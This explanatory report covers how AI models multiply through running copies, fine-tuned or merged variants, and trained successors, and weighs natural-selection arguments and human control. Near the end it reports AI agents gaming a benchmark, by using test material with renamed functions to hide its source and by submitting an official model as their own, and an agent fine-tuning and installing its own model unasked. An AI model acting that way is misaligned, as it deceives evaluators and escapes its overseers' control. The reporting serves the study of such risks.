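# Running copies, fine-tuned variants and trained successors: three forms of AI reproduction

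## What would it mean for an AI system to reproduce?

An AI model can multiply in three ways: someone can run more copies of it on more hardware, alter its weights to make a variant, or train a new model to succeed it. Writers on AI have described all three as reproduction, usually when asking whether AI systems could evolve by natural selection as organisms do. That idea is disputed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defends a warning about "evolvable AI" that the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers overstated. Another question, a practical one, is whether people can limit the spread of AI by controlling the hardware it needs.

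### Weights, training and running copies

To see what weights and training are, consider a simple model that predicts a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and its distance from the city centre. It multiplies the area by one number and the distance by another, then subtracts the second product from the first. Those two numbers are the model's weights, and they start out arbitrary. Training means repeatedly running the formula on flats whose rent is already known, measuring how far off each prediction is, and adjusting both weights slightly to reduce the error.

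Suppose training sets the weights at 20 euros per square metre and 50 euros per kilometre. The predicted rent for a flat of 50 square metres, four kilometres out, is then 20 × 50 − 50 × 4 = 800 euros. Calculating this rent is inference, because the input is new and the weights don't change. The calculation takes two multiplications and one subtraction. Each is an operation on decimal numbers, so the total is three floating-point operations, or FLOP. Engineers measure both training and inference in FLOP.

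The language models behind chatbots follow the same principle with far more weights. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) estimate in *Where is the Mind?* that the most advanced systems are at least twenty times larger. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again with the same weights to get the next.

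Training usually happens in stages. The agency might first fit its formula to rents from the entire country. The result of this first and largest stage is called the base model. The Lisbon office might then fine-tune the base model by continuing the training on a few hundred Lisbon flats, and end up at 24 and 65. AI developers do the same on a much larger scale. They train a base model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it into something people can use.

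*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts a chatbot's weights as part of the model. It excludes the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator supplies along with each user's text) and any database from which the surrounding software fetches documents, though both can affect the chatbot's behaviour. On this definition, a company that rewrites its chatbot's system prompt has changed the product but not the model.

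The weights are stored in a file. To get answers from them, someone has to load them into a computer's memory together with the code that applies them. A running copy is one set of weights loaded into hardware and answering requests. If the agency's Porto office also loads the weights, 20 and 50, onto its own machine, the agency has two running copies of one model.

A session is one conversation or task thread; at the letting agency, that might be one customer asking about flats. A million open conversations do not imply a million running copies of the model, because a single chip can process many conversations in parallel. A single conversation can also move between machines. In an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, one message goes to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the one after that to California. Beckmann and Butlin encounter this mismatch between conversations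 and copies while asking which entity in a language model, if any, would have a mind. During a session, the hardware stores intermediate results for the text so far, and these differ from one session to the next, but all sessions use the same weights.

Who can start a running copy depends first on who has the model's file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter such a model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders send text to the developer's service and get text back.

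### What natural selection requires

The standard test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. In plain words they are:

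1. **Variation.** Individuals in the population differ from one another.
2. **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.
3. **Differing rates of reproduction.** Some variants survive and leave more offspring than others.

The heredity condition here follows Lewontin's 1985 wording. His 1970 version was narrower, requiring a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

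Lewontin's criteria require neither genes nor scarcity. He was explicit that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter, and that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same criteria, AI systems could be under selection even if hardware, the obvious scarce resource, were plentiful.

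One of his examples involves no organisms. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a substance that hampers RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Selection occurred even though the RNA depended on the experimenters to supply the enzyme that copied it.

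Biologists also distinguish replication, the copying of genetic information, from reproduction, the making of a new offspring from one or more parents. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025), a survey of attempts to create life in software, makes this distinction. A human child shows why it matters, because the child is a new individual but its genome as a whole is not a copy of either parent's.

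Richard Dawkins held that natural selection needs replicators, his word for things of which copies are made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives a counterexample in which offspring only loosely resemble their parents. One parent of size 0.75 has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another parent, of size 1, has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The offspring average 0.85 in the first family and 0.9 in the second. This difference of 0.05 is a fifth of the 0.25 difference between the parents, so heritability is 0.2. Despite such poor copying, the average size rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the seven offspring. The rise comes entirely from the larger parent having more offspring, since the average would have stayed at 0.875 if both parents had had the same number of offspring, with the same family averages.

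The effect is tiny, and the entry acknowledges that high fidelity makes adaptation easier. It also notes a possible reply, that imprecise inheritance is a separate process mixed in with selection. But the example shows that resemblance is enough for evolution by selection to begin. This matters for AI because a newly trained model may resemble its predecessor without containing a copy of it.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes simple reproducers, such as bacteria, which use their own machinery, from scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, which rely on something else to reproduce them. AI models look much more like viruses, because a file of weights has no machinery for copying itself and needs people, software and a data centre to do the work.

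### Running copies, variants and successors

Three questions separate the forms: what does someone copy, what changes, and what counts as the parent?

The first form is the running copy. When the Porto office loads the weights 20 and 50 onto its machine, it copies both exactly. The parent, if the word fits at all, is the stored file and not the running copy in Lisbon, which could have been switched off for a week without affecting Porto. This is close to pure replication. Whether it is also reproduction depends on what counts as the individual. Someone who counts running copies will see a new individual, while someone who counts models will see the same one in a second place.

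A variant begins with a copy and then departs from it. The Lisbon office took 20 and 50 and trained onward to 24 and 65, so its parent is the national model. Merging gives a variant more than one parent. If Porto has meanwhile fine-tuned its own version to 18 and 45, the agency can average the two and get 21 and 55, a model that nobody trained directly. (Real merging methods can be more elaborate than an average, though they are still arithmetic on weights.)

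Suppose the agency then decides that the age of the building matters too. It writes a new formula with three weights, sets them to arbitrary values and trains from the beginning. The new model is a successor because it reuses none of the old weights. The agency may still reuse the list of flats, the way of measuring error and what the staff learned the first time. It might also use the old model's predictions as training examples, a technique called distillation. The parent could be the model being replaced, any models that supplied training examples, or the agency's training recipe, so it is hard to say which one it is.

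| Form | What someone copies | What changes | What counts as the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | All the weights, exactly | Only the hardware and the sessions it serves | The stored set of weights |
| Variant | The weights of one or more existing models, as a starting point | Some or all of the weights, through further training or arithmetic | The model or models that supplied the weights |
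| Successor | Data, design and methods, and sometimes the outputs of earlier models | The weights, through new training, and often the size and design as well | Unclear: the model it replaces, the models it was trained on, or the developer's recipe |

The literature on AI evolution mostly does not distinguish these three forms of reproduction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) has a table matching biological terms to their AI counterparts, and it groups fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training under "reproduction". Its organism is a trained model, so a model with a million running copies would count as one organism. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) has a similar table, which lists "modified models or agents" as the counterpart of offspring. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan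 Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses a still wider category. Hendrycks calls Lewontin's heredity condition "retention" and thinks AI meets it through direct copying, modification, and even training from scratch, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

For Hendrycks's immediate purpose I see no error in that grouping, because heredity asks only for resemblance and all three forms can provide it.

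A claim that fits one form of reproduction can mislead when applied to another. Hendrycks imagines future AIs copying their own code and editing it hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that many generations pass within minutes. This scenario involves copies and small edits. Training a large base model takes weeks or months, so a lineage that advances through trained successors would have far fewer generations in which to evolve.

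Lewontin's third condition has the same difficulty, since it requires counting offspring. Suppose one model runs in a million copies but nobody has derived anything from it, while another runs in a dozen copies and has a thousand variants. The first has reproduced more if running copies count as offspring, but less if only variants do.

Confusing the three forms of reproduction causes the most trouble in discussions of control. The claim that humans control AI reproduction covers three acts: starting a copy, altering the weights and training a new model. It can be true of one and false of another. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its say over who runs and alters the model, but still decides whether to train its own next model. A developer that keeps its weights secret can decide who runs and alters its model, so long as nobody steals the file, but it can't stop a rival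 from training a new one.

The three forms overlap. Enough further training can change a variant so much that its developer sells it as a new generation, and a developer can build a successor partly from an older model's weights or outputs. This report discusses these borderline cases later, with the training of successors.

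## What happens when another copy of a model is started?

Starting another copy of a model means loading its existing weights onto more hardware, with no training involved. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) documents one launch in detail. Hyperstack, which rents out computers for AI work, launched a copy of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 28 July 2026, one day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights.

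### From weight files to a running copy

Hyperstack used four machines with eight Nvidia H100s each. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once and has its own fast memory. Each machine downloaded the complete set of weight files, 1,561 GB, in about 32 minutes. Hyperstack then started SGLang on all four. This serving program loads the weights, takes in requests and sends back the model's output. The 32 chips took 41 seconds to connect to one another and a little over five minutes to load the weights from disk. The copy was ready for requests eleven minutes after the launch.

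Small models take less effort to start. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card (a developer's description of its model) for a much smaller open-weight model, gives a one-line command for starting a server.

A running copy has a network address, to which other software sends text. An operator with several copies puts a router in front of them to decide which copy gets each request. A copy that has already worked on a conversation may still have the intermediate results in memory, and can then continue sooner than a copy that has to process the whole text again. A router that sends requests to each copy in turn ignores this difference. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, a set of instructions for serving another large open-weight model, uses a router that takes it into account. The instructions assume that 90% of the text in incoming requests has stored results ready for reuse.

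Sending the request to a different copy takes extra time, but the conversation can continue because the software on the user's side can keep the transcript and resend it with every message. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives an example in which the model lists five numbers in its reasoning but tells the user only three, and the user then asks for the other two. The model can answer correctly only if the software sends back the earlier reasoning along with the visible reply. Any running copy of Kimi K3 that receives all this text can continue the conversation.

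This also makes a copy easy to shut down. The operator stops the program, which frees the chips' memory. Any reply in progress breaks off and the intermediate results disappear, but the weight files stay on disk and another copy can recompute the results from the transcript. Hyperstack ran its copy on spare machines that it rents out at a discount and can take back when it needs them. It advises customers to treat such a cluster as disposable.

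### Why memory is the first limit

A running copy normally keeps all its weights in accelerator memory. The memory they need is roughly the number of parameters (here, the same thing as weights) multiplied by the number of bytes each one takes up. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and a 4-bit number takes half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits.

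Gemma 4 31B has 30.7 billion parameters, so the rule gives 61 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. Google lists 69.9 GB and 17.5 GB, which include an allowance for overhead. The 4-bit version fits on one good consumer graphics card. The smallest model in the Gemma 4 family needs about 1.1 GB in its mobile format, so a phone can hold a running copy.

Reducing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 means rounding every weight, which is called quantization. Google warns that models at lower precision are less capable, although developers can avoid most of the loss by training the model to tolerate rounding. Strictly speaking, a rounded model is a variant rather than a copy, since its weights differ from the original's. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights and released it that way, so a 4-bit copy has the same weights as the original.

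Precision also affects how many chips a large model needs. vLLM is another serving program, and its developers publish set-ups for individual models. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 744 billion parameters, or 1,488 GB at 16 bits. Eight Nvidia H200s have only 1,128 GB between them, so vLLM's *GLM-5.1* spreads the model over sixteen. GLM-5.2 is almost exactly the same size, but vLLM's *GLM-5.2* stores it at 8 bits and needs only eight H200s. Nvidia's 4-bit set-up uses four B200s, a newer chip with more memory.

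Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to 896 "experts", and it uses only 16 of them for each token. Using only about 104 billion parameters per token saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't save memory because the next token may need different experts. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 GB, but the files total 1,561 GB because some parts of the model use higher precision.

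No single chip can hold that much. Hyperstack split every layer across 32 chips, which have to exchange results constantly while they produce a token. With sixteen H100s, each would have had to hold about 98 GB of weights, more than its 80 GB of memory. Sixty-four would not have worked either, at least with this way of dividing the model, because each layer has 96 parallel components called attention heads, and 64 chips can't share them equally without splitting some. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a machine with eight B300s.

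| Model | Bits per weight | Weights by the rule | Published requirement | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 15 GB | 17.5 GB of memory | Google |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 61 GB | 69.9 GB of memory | Google |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 372 GB | 4 B200 chips | NVIDIA |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 743 GB | 8 H200 chips | vLLM |
| GLM-5.1 | 16 | 1,488 GB | 16 H200 chips | vLLM |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 8 B300 chips | vLLM |
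| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 32 H100 chips | Hyperstack |

These set-ups work but may not be efficient. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections.

### What each session adds

Each session needs memory in addition to the weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, when split over eight chips, needs about 54 MB on each chip per session, whatever the session's length, plus about 27 KB for every token. A session of 100,000 tokens therefore takes nearly 2.8 GB on each chip, and one of a million tokens takes about 27 GB. Under the usual way of dividing the model, every chip stores all of the per-token data, so adding chips doesn't reduce the amount on each one. LMSYS also describes a method that divides this data among the chips.

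When Hyperstack started a copy of Kimi K3, the program loaded the weights, then reserved room for 140,352 tokens across all sessions and set a limit of 49 simultaneous requests. If 49 sessions shared that room equally, each would get fewer than 2,900 tokens. Hyperstack presents the launch as offering the model's full context of one million tokens, and the server's settings permit it, but by the figures in the log, a session that long would not fit.

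In small models a single session can take up as much memory as the weights. *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, by kaitchup, estimates that the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B needs 17 to 20 GB for its weights, and that one session of the maximum length, about 262,000 tokens, brings the total to between 37 and 40 GB. When many sessions begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the serving program can save memory by storing the results for that text once and reusing them.

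### What differs between copies with identical weights

Two sessions with the same weights can behave very differently. One may have a system prompt with instructions to give legal advice, and the other may have instructions to tell jokes. One may have access to a web browser or a program that runs code. Many products also have a "memory", which often consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software saves and adds to the prompt.

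Sessions can also diverge by chance, because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Google DeepMind recommends this for Gemma 4, with the choice restricted to the most likely tokens. Suppose the model is describing a flat and gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "quiet" 0.3 and "central" 0.1. Two sessions with the same prompt will pick the same word with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so more often than not they will pick different words and continue different texts from there.

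Two sessions can have different prompts, tools and random choices whether they run on the same copy or on separate copies. A second running copy therefore mainly adds capacity.

Copies with the same weights can still differ slightly, because the code and hardware that apply the weights can vary. For example, Moonshot AI designed Kimi K3 to use 8-bit numbers for its intermediate results, while Hyperstack's H100s used 16-bit ones. Errors in serving software can also cause differences. LMSYS found that an early version of one of its memory-saving methods used a slightly wrong formula to update the stored state of a session. The outputs all looked correct, but the state was gradually drifting from its correct value.

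### How many copies are there?

The number of copies in Hyperstack's launch depends on what is counted. Each of the four machines had a complete set of weight files, but together they ran only one copy of the model, spread over 32 chips. That copy could work on up to 49 requests at once. Even more sessions could be open, since a session does not use the chips while its user is reading or typing.

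Even the number of running copies can be ambiguous. Large operators often use one group of chips to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and each group holds a full set of weights. vLLM supports this arrangement for Kimi K3. Neither group answers requests alone, so by the definition used here the two groups are one running copy, although the weights are in accelerator memory twice.

Agents complicate the count further. An agent is a model working through a task in many steps, with software that lets it use tools. It may start sub-agents, each a new session with its own instructions. MarkTechPost's *Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6* reports that an earlier Moonshot AI model can coordinate 300 sub-agents in parallel. One task given to that model may therefore start 300 more sessions, but nobody has to load the weights again if the existing copies have room for them.

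OpenAI has used far more agents than that on a single mathematics problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can, for a fluid under a smooth external force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at the same time.

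All the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model and could run code and read a stored version of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups and let agents in the same group message one another. It asked some groups to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. In a side project, nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

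The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of about 410,000 per second.

OpenAI does not say how many running copies this took, and the number can't be worked out from the number of agents alone. With Kimi K3, serving 10,000 agents at once would take 205 running copies on Hyperstack's settings, with 49 requests per copy. At 256 requests per copy, a load that LMSYS tested, it would take 40. The number could be lower still, because an agent waiting for a program to finish needs no output from the model.

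Agents that share weights and hardware can also fail together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this risk with OpenAI's run. Ten thousand agents on one model are less independent than ten thousand mathematicians, even if OpenAI gives the agents different instructions and encourages them to try different approaches.

OpenAI was still training the model while the agents ran, and it switched them to a further trained version when one became available. The switch replaced the parent model with a variant, but someone counting agents would have seen the same ones before and after.

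## How is a variant made by fine-tuning or merging?

Most variants, including the one OpenAI switched its mathematics agents to, are made by training existing weights further. The alternative is merging, which needs little or no training.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions with good answers, and runs them through the model in small batches. At each token of an answer, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the example. It works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make that token more or less likely, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Developers train base models in the same way, on far more data.

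Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store each weight, a correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, estimated in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) that this requires roughly ten times as many accelerators as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

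W' = W + BA

where A is a matrix with very few rows and B is a matrix with equally few columns. That small number is the rank. (In practice there is also a constant in front of BA, which lets developers use similar training settings at different ranks.)

If W has three rows and three columns and the adapter has rank 1, training might make A the row (0.1, 0, 0.3) and B the column (1, 2, 0). Multiplying them gives a table of changes with rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). The adapter has six trained numbers, only three fewer than the number of changes. The reduction is much greater for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with eight billion weights. That matrix has 16,777,216 entries. An adapter of rank 16 needs 16 × 4,096 numbers for A and as many for B, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the number of entries in the matrix. At rank 1 the total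 is 8,192.

Training starts with B at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA to W and save an ordinary full-size model, or keep the adapter as a separate small file. Separate adapters make running copies even harder to count, because a server can hold many adapters alongside a single set of base weights and apply a different one to each request. One running copy of a base model can therefore serve many variants at once.

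### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It tuned the learning rate, meaning the size of each adjustment, separately for every set-up. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have disadvantaged one of them.

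On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Adapters also did worse when each training update used many examples, and a higher rank didn't help.

Results also depended on where the adapters went. Many developers had followed the original LoRA paper's advice to adapt only the attention matrices, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by also adapting the other large matrices, which hold most of the weights. The number of trained parameters did not explain the difference, since an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters performed worse than one with 240 million in the other matrices.

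*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, in one case using about 20 billion tokens of text. Adapters learned less of the new material and forgot less of the old. A rough calculation shows why 20 billion tokens would be too much for an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at around one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion parameters, enough to store 1.4 billion bits, while the text could contain up to 20 billion. A model doesn't need to memorise the text perfectly, so the 20 billion figure overstates what it has to learn, but the gap is large.

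### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a person or another model to write the answers, while reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's own answers. The model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely.

Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. In a common version of the method, the software subtracts this average from each score, so the correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

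An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but it is marked only right or wrong, which gives the model at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about three million parameters, and in the lab's experiments it reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3 8B on harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves.

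All of these tests used maths problems with checkable answers, and the lab says other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each attempt. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing the experiments with the company's free training library. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze describes adding adapters to another training program, prime-rl, and explains in much the same way that an adapter's main limit is how much information the training signal carries.

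### Merging by averaging and by task arithmetic

The simplest way to merge variants is to average them. The letting agency averaged its Lisbon variant (24 and 65) and its Porto variant (18 and 45) to get 21 and 55.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the base model, here 20 and 50, from each variant. Lisbon's difference is (+4, +15) and Porto's is (−2, −5).
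2. Multiply each difference by a chosen coefficient, which sets how strongly that variant counts.
3. Add the results to the base. With both coefficients at 1, the merged model is (20 + 4 − 2, 50 + 15 − 5), or 22 and 60.

With both coefficients at one half, the result is 21 and 55 again, so a plain average is a special case of task arithmetic.

Neither merged model suits Lisbon or Porto very well, because the two offices had changed both weights in opposite directions. Merging is more promising when the differences mostly don't interfere with each other, as may be the case if one variant has learned Japanese and another maths. Some methods therefore discard the smallest changes and resolve conflicts of sign before adding the differences together.

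All this arithmetic pairs each weight with the weight in the same position in the other model. The matrices must therefore have the same shape, which normally means the models share an architecture. A shared architecture isn't enough, because two models can do the same job with their parts in a different order.

A slightly larger rent model might first compute two intermediate numbers and then combine them. In one model, the first number is the area and the second is the distance, and the rent is 20 times the first minus 50 times the second. Another model, trained separately, has the two numbers and their output weights in the opposite order. Both models predict 800 euros for the flat of 50 square metres, four kilometres out. Averaging the two models makes each intermediate number half the area plus half the distance, which is 27, and each output weight the average of 20 and −50, which is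 −15. The merged model predicts a rent of −810 euros.

Large networks have thousands of interchangeable parts in every layer, and nothing makes separate training runs put them in the same order. Variants of one base model start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb it. Some methods match up the parts of separately trained models before merging, but merging is much easier when the models share a base.

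### Letting a search choose the recipe

Merging still requires choosing the coefficients, and a large model may have a separate one for each layer of each parent. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to choose them. The algorithm proposes a batch of recipes, builds and tests the merged model for each, and then proposes a new batch similar to the best ones. It doesn't train any of the merged models.

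The parents were Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and two maths models, WizardMath and Abel. All three have seven billion parameters and descend from the same open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The aim was a model that could do maths in Japanese.

Akiba and colleagues searched for merged models in two ways. One search adjusted how much each parent contributed to the merged weights. The other kept the parents' weights unchanged and varied the path through their layers, so that text might pass through some layers of one parent and then some of another. This path can include more layers than any one parent has, so the resulting models had about ten billion parameters. A third model combined both methods.

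| Model | Parameters | Japanese maths test | Average of nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 7 billion | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 7 billion | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 7 billion | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge by mixing weights | 7 billion | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Merge by rearranging layers | 10 billion | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Merge by both | 10 billion | 40.0 | 66.2 |
| Swallow, for comparison | 70 billion | 45.2 | 71.5 |

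The model with mixed weights beat all three parents at maths by more than eleven points, and also beat Swallow, a Japanese model ten times its size. The search optimised for Japanese maths, so a gain there was to be expected. The average over nine tests is more impressive, though it includes some losses. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the merged model scored 65.7 and Shisa Gamma scored 72.1. Rearranging layers did badly in this comparison, and when used alone it produced a model with a lower average than any of the parents.

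The search determined the proportions and the path through the layers, but people chose nearly everything else, including the three parents, the questions used to judge the recipes, and the kinds of recipe the search could try. The algorithm is accurately described as "evolutionary", but Sakana AI set the target it evolved recipes towards.

Later work has made such searches easier to run and reduced the compute they need. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Mergenetic, a software library for evolutionary merging. It also reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which recipe to test next, gives competitive merges after far fewer tests. Bayesian optimisation works best when only the mixing coefficients need to be chosen. The survey still favours evolutionary algorithms for finding new arrangements of layers.

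### Agents that do the fine-tuning

An AI agent that can write code and look for data has much more freedom than an evolutionary search, which can only try the kinds of recipes that people have laid out for it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use this freedom. They gave each agent a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. They provided no training data or starter code, and they did not allow the agent to train on the test's questions or submit a different model.

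In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the base version of Gemma 3 4B at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script that used LoRA, and added a filter to remove test questions. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that was stopping the model from loading, and used the remaining time for a last run on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%.

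The full benchmark pairs four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, including maths, science, programming and health advice. The overall score is a weighted average. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for newer agents.

| Who did the fine-tuning | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
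| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2, in Anthropic's Claude Code software | 31.7 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2, in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1 | Both |

TrainExplorer is a set of cooperating agents. One picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. The others then run experiments that change one thing at a time, so they can tell what helped. This is meant to stop the agents from settling on the first method they try. GLM-5.2 switched methods in 37.5% of cases with TrainExplorer, and Claude Code in 9.5%.

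Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily, since teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers would be enough. They thought that further progress would need better methods. Agents have now passed that score, and neither paper tested the strongest models available by late 2026. On one test, of writing correct calls to software functions, TrainExplorer averaged 92% and the official models 85%. However, the official models have to be good at many things, while the agent prepared a separate model for each test. The benchmark shows that agents can make small, specialised variants without help, but not that they can make a large general-purpose assistant.

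Agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating, and it flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs. In one of these runs, the agent renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to hide their source. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model it was supposed to improve. Flagged runs received the base model's score.

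Fine-tuning can produce a variant that is good at fine-tuning other models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks and had frontier models work on them. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters that is small enough to run on modest hardware, on the records of 324 good sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with GLM-5.2, which scored 29.5 in the same set-up. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the researchers used a weaker chip and supplied datasets in advance.

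People asked for the training in all these experiments, but *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that fine-tuned its own model without being asked to. The same open-weight model powered the agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. When the application gave wrong answers, the researchers asked the agent to fix it. The agent had access to the weights and to training tools. It attributed the errors to the model, fine-tuned it, and installed the new version for the application and for future instances of itself. Agents were less likely to propose this when there was an obvious fix in the application's code, and even capable agents did not always complete the whole update.

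### Why a small change can have a large effect

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can match full fine-tuning at maths, even though it has less than 0.04% as many parameters as the model.

Part of the reason is in the formula for LoRA. In the example above, A was the row (0.1, 0, 0.3) and B the column (1, 2, 0). If the input is (0, 5, 0), multiplying it by A gives zero, and the adapter adds nothing to the output. If the input is (10, 0, 10), multiplying it by A gives 4, and the adapter adds (4, 8, 0). An adapter can therefore greatly change a model's response to a particular kind of input while leaving its response to most inputs almost unchanged.

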